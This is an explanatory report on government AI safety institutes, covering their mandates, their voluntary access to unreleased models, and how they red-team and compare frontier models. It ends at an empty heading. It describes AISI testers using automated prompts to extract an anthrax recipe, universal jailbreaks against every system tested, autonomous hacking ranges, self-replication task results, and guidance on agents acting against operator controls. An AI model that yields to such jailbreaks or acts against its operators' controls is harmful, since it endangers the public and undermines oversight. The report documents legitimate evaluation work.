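# Which safety research government AI safety institutes are positioned to do

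## What are government AI safety institutes?

A government AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of them cannot give companies orders. They measure, publish and advise, while other parts of government write the rules. The UK opened the first institute in November 2023. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries, often supported by the UK.

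Other organizations were already working on AI safety when governments set up the institutes. AI companies test their own models and employ safety researchers. Universities and nonprofits publish on the same problems, and security agencies know things about weapons and hacking that the others don't. An institute with limited staff has to choose its work, and a sensible choice depends partly on what these other organizations can do.

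### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute began as a temporary taskforce. In April 2023 the prime minister and the technology secretary announced a Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" means a large general-purpose model) with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and wanted it to have the same speed and delegated authority. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems.

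The taskforce became a permanent body, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), on 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak's government announced the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The taskforce's other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed in the science and technology department.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the fullest account of what AISI was for. AISI's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The government said a state should do this work itself because developers' own safety tests followed no common standard and nobody outside could verify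 the results. It added that some tests required very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments had.

AISI's limits were also explicit. It is not a regulator, does not decide whether a company may release a model, and does not certify any system as safe. The government told it to take up research that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing. This is a reasonable first attempt at saying what an institute should work on, but it is rough, because a great deal of work goes undone and an institute might do some of it badly.

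On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its stated scope changed, although Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The 2023 plan had included testing for biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

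The AI Security Institute's research programme extends beyond the weapons, hacking and crime that the 2025 announcement emphasised. Examples of its research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control (how to oversee systems that may be somewhat misaligned), autonomy, influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. The institute describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it also looks for remedies, in its own teams and through grants. Its present mandate therefore covers both measuring and reducing risks, including the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

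### The American centre and its three names

The US announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as freeing innovators from censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

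On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). By mid-October the centre was publishing under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

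The mandate on the web page NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. It has six tasks:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
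- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for security holes, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluation methods and tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
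- represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and in the making of international standards.

Several of these tasks have no obvious counterpart in AISI's programme. CAISI serves American competitiveness as well as security. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of American AI and the tracking of competition with China among CAISI's focus areas.

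The six tasks don't include alignment research, but CAISI's work sometimes comes close to it. CAISI wrote NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The document gives AI companies ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents in which an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal) does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that compromises its operator's controls. AISI would classify much of this work as AI control.

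### Other countries and the network

The OECD describes AISI as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Japan set up its institute in early 2024. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, while Canada and South Korea founded new institutes. Canada's institute shares the initials CAISI with the US one. Australia announced its institute in November 2025.

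The EU AI Office is a regulator that also does testing, whereas most national institutes can only pass their findings to others. It is part of the European Commission and is responsible for implementing the EU's AI Act. Kore and Dhawan point out in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the office contains an AI Safety Unit, which links technical evaluation directly to enforcement.

Cooperation began with bilateral partnerships. At the Bletchley launch, the UK already had partnerships with the US institute and Singapore's government, and the AI Security Institute reported one with Canada's institute in 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Kore and Dhawan say the network is meant to coordinate research, share ways of testing and work towards common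 approaches to risk assessment. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes, and a list of updates from NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

### Evaluation, elicitation, safeguards and alignment

The institutes mostly do evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well safeguards restrain it. Some evaluations are automated sets of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts attack the model to get harmful output from it. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people perform a task with AI help than a comparison group does without it. In agent tests, evaluators give the model tools and a goal. To measure hacking ability, for instance, they might build a copy of an office network with known weaknesses, set the model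 to work inside it, and record how far it gets. Evaluations done before the developer releases the model are called pre-deployment testing.

The result is a measurement, and the UK government stressed at the outset that it is not a pass/fail verdict. The government also warned that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a system can do. Much of that problem lies in elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that gets one attempt at the hacking exercise and cannot run code will probably fail. The same model may succeed if it has a command line, a place to keep notes and a hundred attempts. Testers therefore cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model or the test was weak. Under the 2023 plan, AISI was to work on this "evaluation-capability gap", in which testers underestimate a system.

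Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can train the model to refuse, add filters that scan questions and answers, or watch accounts for signs of abuse. Safeguards complicate testing because a refusal can look like an inability. Evaluators would like the safeguards switched off when testing whether a model could help make a weapon, but they need them on to test whether a criminal could get that help from the public product. These are separate tests, and a model may do badly on either.

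Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to show that they do. It typically produces a training method, a theory or a way of checking a model's motives, whereas an evaluation produces a finding about a particular model. The two overlap, because alignment researchers need some evaluations, such as tests of whether a model deceives its operators, to find out whether their methods work. Both draw on the same limited pool of people, so the institutes have to decide how to divide their staff between the two.

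### Comparative advantage

Even if a company's safety team were better than an institute's team at everything, there would still be work that the institute ought to do. The reason is comparative advantage, an economic principle usually credited to David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain why countries gain from trade. A body has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other valuable work by doing that task than anyone else would, even if it isn't the best at the task.

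In a hypothetical example, a company's team could produce 6 evaluations, 6 alignment results, or any mix in between in a year. An institute's team could produce 4 evaluations or 1 alignment result in the same time.

| Team | Evaluations only | Alignment results only | What one evaluation costs | What one alignment result costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 | 6 | 1 alignment result | 1 evaluation |
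| Institute | 4 | 1 | ¼ of an alignment result | 4 evaluations |

The company is more productive at both kinds of work. But an evaluation takes the company as long as an alignment result, while it takes the institute only a quarter as long. If both teams split their year evenly, the company produces 3 evaluations and 3 alignment results, and the institute produces 2 evaluations and half an alignment result, for a total of 5 evaluations and 3½ alignment results. If the institute instead does only evaluations, and the company runs 1 evaluation and spends the rest of its year on alignment, the total is 5 evaluations and 5 alignment results. This division of work yields one and a half more alignment results without either team becoming more productive at either task.

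The conclusion depends on the ratios. If the institute's team could produce 5 alignment results a year, it would give up 1.25 of them for each evaluation, more than the company gives up, and should move to alignment. So a person who wants institutes to do alignment research only has to show that they are less far behind the companies in alignment than in evaluation, not that they are better at alignment.

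The arithmetic assumes that an evaluation is equally useful whoever runs it, but a company cannot credibly test its rivals' models. It stands to gain if those models look dangerous, and its rivals have good reason to refuse it access to unreleased ones. When a company tests its own models, it has an incentive to make them look safe, which is why the UK government promised in 2023 that developers would not be "marking their own homework". For a comparison between companies, the 6 in the company's row should be closer to 0. The example also assumes that a company with fewer evaluations to run will use the spare time for alignment, when it might use it for its next product.

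Real cases involve more than two bodies, and nobody knows the numbers. What one can compare are the features that determine them:

- access to models, above all before release and without their safeguards;
- authority, meaning legal power to demand that access or to act on a result;
- secret knowledge, such as classified information about weapons or hostile hackers;
- freedom from a commercial stake in how the test comes out;
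- money, and how long the funder has promised it for;
- staff, and the salaries that attract them;
- computing power, which both testing and research consume;
- independence from ministers and from the companies under test, which a body can lack even if it sells no AI.

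## What access do the institutes have to unreleased models, and on what authority?

Developers give AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States access to unreleased models voluntarily and can withdraw it. The EU has compulsory powers, but they apply mainly to models already on the market. South Korean law establishes the country's institute but gives it no right to see models before release.

| | How government testers get unreleased models | Power to demand access | Power to stop a model |
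|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI's agreements with five developers, and a separate voluntary framework under a June 2026 executive order | None in either scheme | None in either scheme, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| United Kingdom | Developers' cooperation with AISI | None for AISI | None for AISI |
| European Union | No routine test before release | Yes, for models on the market | Yes |
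| South Korea | No statutory route for the institute | The science ministry can demand information and investigate | The ministry can order a company to end a breach of the law |

### The United States

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US institute in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST "access to major new models" from both companies, before and after public release. They did not provide for publishing anything about the tests, and other frontier developers had not signed such agreements.

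In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI. These cover pre-deployment evaluations and "targeted research", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to match Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do, and neither can normally enforce it in court.

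A month later the White House added a second channel, in which CAISI has no defined part. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, and required them to consult NIST's director, among other officials. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director selects for their hacking ability, using a classified benchmark. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biological viruses would fall outside it.

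Under the framework a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer that provided a model for only two days would still comply. The order also rules out compulsion, since nothing in the section authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models, including frontier models.

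It is hard to know how the framework works in practice. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the document by the 1 August deadline but would not publish it. The thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the president signed the executive order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The bureau acted without the order's testing process, which could not yet have begun. It apparently did so because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries might get round the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity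 Policy* (2026).

In the United States, the bodies that test models have no power over them, while a bureau with no role in testing can cut off most of the world's population from a model, apparently on another company's tip. The episode also affects how voluntary cooperation with testing is. The Brennan Center points out that developers seem free to release a model over the government's objections, but know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they do. They may therefore cooperate with CAISI partly out of fear of the rest of the government. That fear makes access more reliable than the agreements alone suggest, though that reliability depends on who is in office and their attitude at the time.

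### The United Kingdom

AISI has less legal authority to see unreleased models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and the second was the lack of statutory powers for model access.

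Ministers have brought in no bill to give AISI those powers. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 come near enough to cause confusion:

- At the start of September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.
- Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, presented an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was unlikely to become law without the government's support.
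- On 19 October the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

People disagree about how far the amendment goes. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and punish those that refuse. Both accounts may be right, since the first describes the clause's purpose and the second its outer limit, and the details will come later. But even on Smith's reading, a developer comes within the bill as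 a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre uses its model, and by then the model has normally been released. A month after the government tabled the amendment, the Commons committee still included missing access powers in its published list of gaps.

The weakness of the arrangement had become obvious in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, there were reports that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

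On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI would keep its pre-release access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, attributed the interruption to a White House hold. This is consistent with the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

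AISI needs permission from the developer and, in effect, from Washington. The June export directive also suggests this, because its ban on access by any foreign national, on its face, covers British civil servants.

### The European Union and South Korea

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the EU AI Office can compel developers to give it access to their models. The office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, the office can test a model itself if the documents leave it unsure whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a risk on a European scale. It can require access through the developer's API or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts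 to do the testing.

If an evaluation finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses access, under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to products, however, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which can happen during training. The office may therefore hear about a model early, but notification does not give it a month of access to attack the model.

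South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, names the country's AI safety institute and lets the science minister run it. This gives the institute a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI, since a body provided for by statute is harder to abolish. The Act also requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to assess and reduce risks and report to the ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order companies to correct them. The institute researches risks and test methods and supports the ministry. None of these provisions entitles the institute to access a model before release.

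### From agreement to publication

Most pre-release tests follow roughly the same course, whichever institute runs them, and begin with an agreement with the developer. Executive Order 14409 gives an idea of the usual terms, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders who might leak or steal the model, intellectual property, and limits on how the government may use what it learns. Unreleased frontier models are very valuable to thieves, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about them in federal systems creates a target.

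The developer then provides access, usually by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers send it instructions remotely. To test both capabilities and safeguards, testers need two versions of the model, one with the safeguards reduced or removed and one as the public will get it. Before release, only the developer can supply either version.

In May, a reporter watched four members of AISI's safeguards team try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The companies don't tell AISI how they train their models, so its testers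 can establish that a safeguard fails but have to guess why.

The testers then report to the developer, usually before anyone else hears of the result. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix the problems and report back. The developer gets free testing by skilled attackers and AISI gets to see the model, which probably explains much of why voluntary access has worked as well as it has.

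Publication is the last step, and it is optional. AISI publishes some of its findings and shares many others only with particular government agencies and companies. It has good reasons for this, since a detailed account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would be dangerous. But outsiders usually can't tell as a result whether an institute tested a given model and found little, tested it and found something alarming, or never had access to it.

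### The April 2026 test of Mythos

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview is the best public example of what access to an unreleased model can produce. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, so the EU AI Office did not have it. The Office's enforcement powers were still almost four months away. AISI published its findings on 13 April.

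The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the test's two parts. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these at four levels, from technically minded non-expert to expert. Mythos had five attempts on average and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

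These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so the second part used a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish. AISI's range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

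| Model and range | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (next best), The Last Ones | 0 | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 0 | not stated |

No model had finished the range before. Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better than AISI did. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

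AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. Testers had also told the model to attack and given it network access. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had such access. AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended systems.

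Ten attempts is also a small sample. With three successes, the usual margin of error puts a model's true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the 30% success rate because it also rests on the average number of steps.

In a later round of tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used a newer checkpoint, meaning a later saved version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in five. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real change, because no model had completed it before. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release. Testing a model once before launch is therefore not enough, and an access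 agreement covering only new models would miss such jumps.

After the test, AISI advised organizations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs. It had no say over who could use Mythos; Anthropic had decided that before AISI published anything.

### What consent costs

The most obvious drawback is the short time for testing. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days, and the Brennan Center reports that Trump rejected that draft for fear of stifling innovation. In the 30 days that remain, testers have to run their tests, argue with the developer about how serious the flaws are, and agree on repairs, which also take time. A month is long enough for an automated hacking test like the one on Mythos but may well be too short for an experiment with human volunteers, so the deadline also influences which risks an institute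 can examine before release.

The need for consent is the more serious problem because it affects how every other result can be interpreted. A developer that expects an embarrassing finding can skip the test. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, and the White House hold may explain at least part of the September trouble instead. But as long as developers can withhold models, the public can learn almost nothing from the absence of a bad report. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that the American order's voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short.

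The Commons committee noted that cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. In October Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". That he made this a request suggests he had no power to stop a release, although he also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In late November David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office about two possible checks on frontier AI. One was Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model, which the company had already made, and the other was a set of proposals, not yet adopted, to let the US government halt development temporarily.

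Smith argues that legal powers to access models could lead companies to withhold them from Britain, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The worry is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly. Britain had no law giving AISI access to models, so something else must explain at least some of the delay, and the EU's rate was only four percentage points higher.

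Jurisdiction is a bigger obstacle because, as the committee acknowledged, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, which is how the EU regulates American companies. A right to test models on sale would guarantee AISI access only after release, when it can already use the public version. The right would add access to the version without safeguards, and perhaps some information about training. To guarantee access before release, the law would have to make pre-release testing a condition of sale. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize such a requirement in the United States, and a developer could respond to a British one by launching in Britain last.

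## Can the institutes compare different companies' models fairly?

The institutes can compare models more fairly than developers can, because they give every model the same tasks and don't sell any of the models. But an institute still chooses the tasks and how much computing power each model may use, and these choices can change the ranking.

In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI and DeepSeek could reach different conclusions without either misreporting its results, because they had mostly chosen different tests. When CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond, it reproduced the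 company's result.

### Why developers' own scores don't match

A developer decides which results to publish and has a reason to prefer the flattering ones. Public tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions and answers end up in a model's training data and the model reproduces solutions it could not have worked out. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worst relative to American models on tests that DeepSeek's report did not include, two of which CAISI considered uncontaminated because their tasks weren't public.

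Scores can also differ when two companies use the same test. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, recommends giving its model GLM-5.2 a short mathematics prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the model's scores were 5–10% lower, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The software around a model, known as a scaffold, matters about as much. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

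Scores also depend on the computing budget, which testers usually set as a maximum number of tokens. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. Two honest companies using different limits could therefore publish very different scores for the same model on the same test.

### How an institute makes scores comparable

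CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw V4 Pro's results. It ran the models in the same basic scaffold with the same token limits, and downloaded the Chinese models to its own servers. It also used the developers' recommended settings, including Z.ai's prompt, so it didn't handicap the Chinese models by unknowingly running them incorrectly.

Equal treatment is harder to define for elicitation. A standard scaffold may happen to suit one model better than others, but tuning the scaffold for each model is also unfair if testers spend two weeks on one and an afternoon on another. The best solution would be to spend the same effort tuning the scaffold for each model, which takes a lot of work. AISI admits that it did no special tuning for the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) in a July 2026 comparison, and that it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

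Human baselines let the institutes compare models with experts as well as with each other. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A model that scored 60% in biology would have done much better than the experts, though its score would look mediocre without that comparison.

Finally, the institutes repeat their tests and publish the uncertainty in their results. For the Trends Report, AISI normally ran each task ten times per model, worked out a success rate for each task, and used the spread of those rates across tasks to calculate the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average).

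### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's December 2025 Trends Report combined two years of tests on more than 30 models and mainly covered change over time.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | under 9% solved (late 2023) | 50% solved |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% solved (late 2023) | over 40% solved |
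| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself to other computers | under 5% solved (early 2023) | over 60% solved |
| Biology questions, relative to experts' 38% | 40% below the experts (2022) | up to 60% above them |

The "60% above" figure is relative and equals about 61% of the available marks. AISI warned that the copying tasks were much simpler than real self-copying would be, and it found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

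AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's defences against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's. More capable models weren't reliably better defended. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

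AISI did not name the two systems, or most of the others. It said it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. Withholding the names protects the relationships its access depends on, since developers would probably share less if they expected to come last in a published table. But a hospital or bank choosing between two chatbots could learn that one might be 40 times harder to break without learning which one.

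By the end of October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had listed no second edition of its Trends Report among its posts, but several posts update the report's figures. The Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI's later estimate, for models since late 2024, is 4.7 months, and even that comes from tests with a low token limit. The report's finding that models were just starting to complete expert-level hacking tasks was also out of date by April 2026, when AISI tested Mythos Preview.

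UK AISI has also become more willing to name models. It now publishes results for individual American models, and its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares named Chinese and American models.

### How CAISI measures a model's lag

CAISI has named the models it compares since it was renamed in 2025. That September, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The largest performance gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. In November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

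A table of 19 scores is hard to summarise, and averaging them can mislead because some tests are much harder than others. For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the chance that the model solves the task is

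p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from all the results, which in the V4 Pro evaluation covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Models can take different tasks because the method doesn't penalise a model for taking a harder set. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

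It then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with a similar score and compares release dates. The statistical error is small. If American models improved from roughly 800 to 1,260 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, they gained nearly 60 points a month, so V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters much more. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of two months, while those CAISI chose suggested eight.

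The statistical model behind the score also treats ability as a single quantity, though it clearly varies by subject. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% on a test of abstract reasoning. If CAISI gave mathematics more weight, the lag would shrink. An overall lag is therefore of little use to somebody worried about hacking. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

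AISI's July comparison provides a useful check, because it used AISI's own hacking tasks.

| Model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
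| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to the same American model, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one institute's tasks. GLM-5.2's lag was longer on simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack, but AISI treats that comparison as weaker because it has fewer of them.

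Z.ai released the next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights (the files needed to run the model) for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its security controls. NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3 among CAISI's updates. Japan's institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, about two months after the public could first download the model. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since its predecessor.

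### The joint British and American test of Kimi K3

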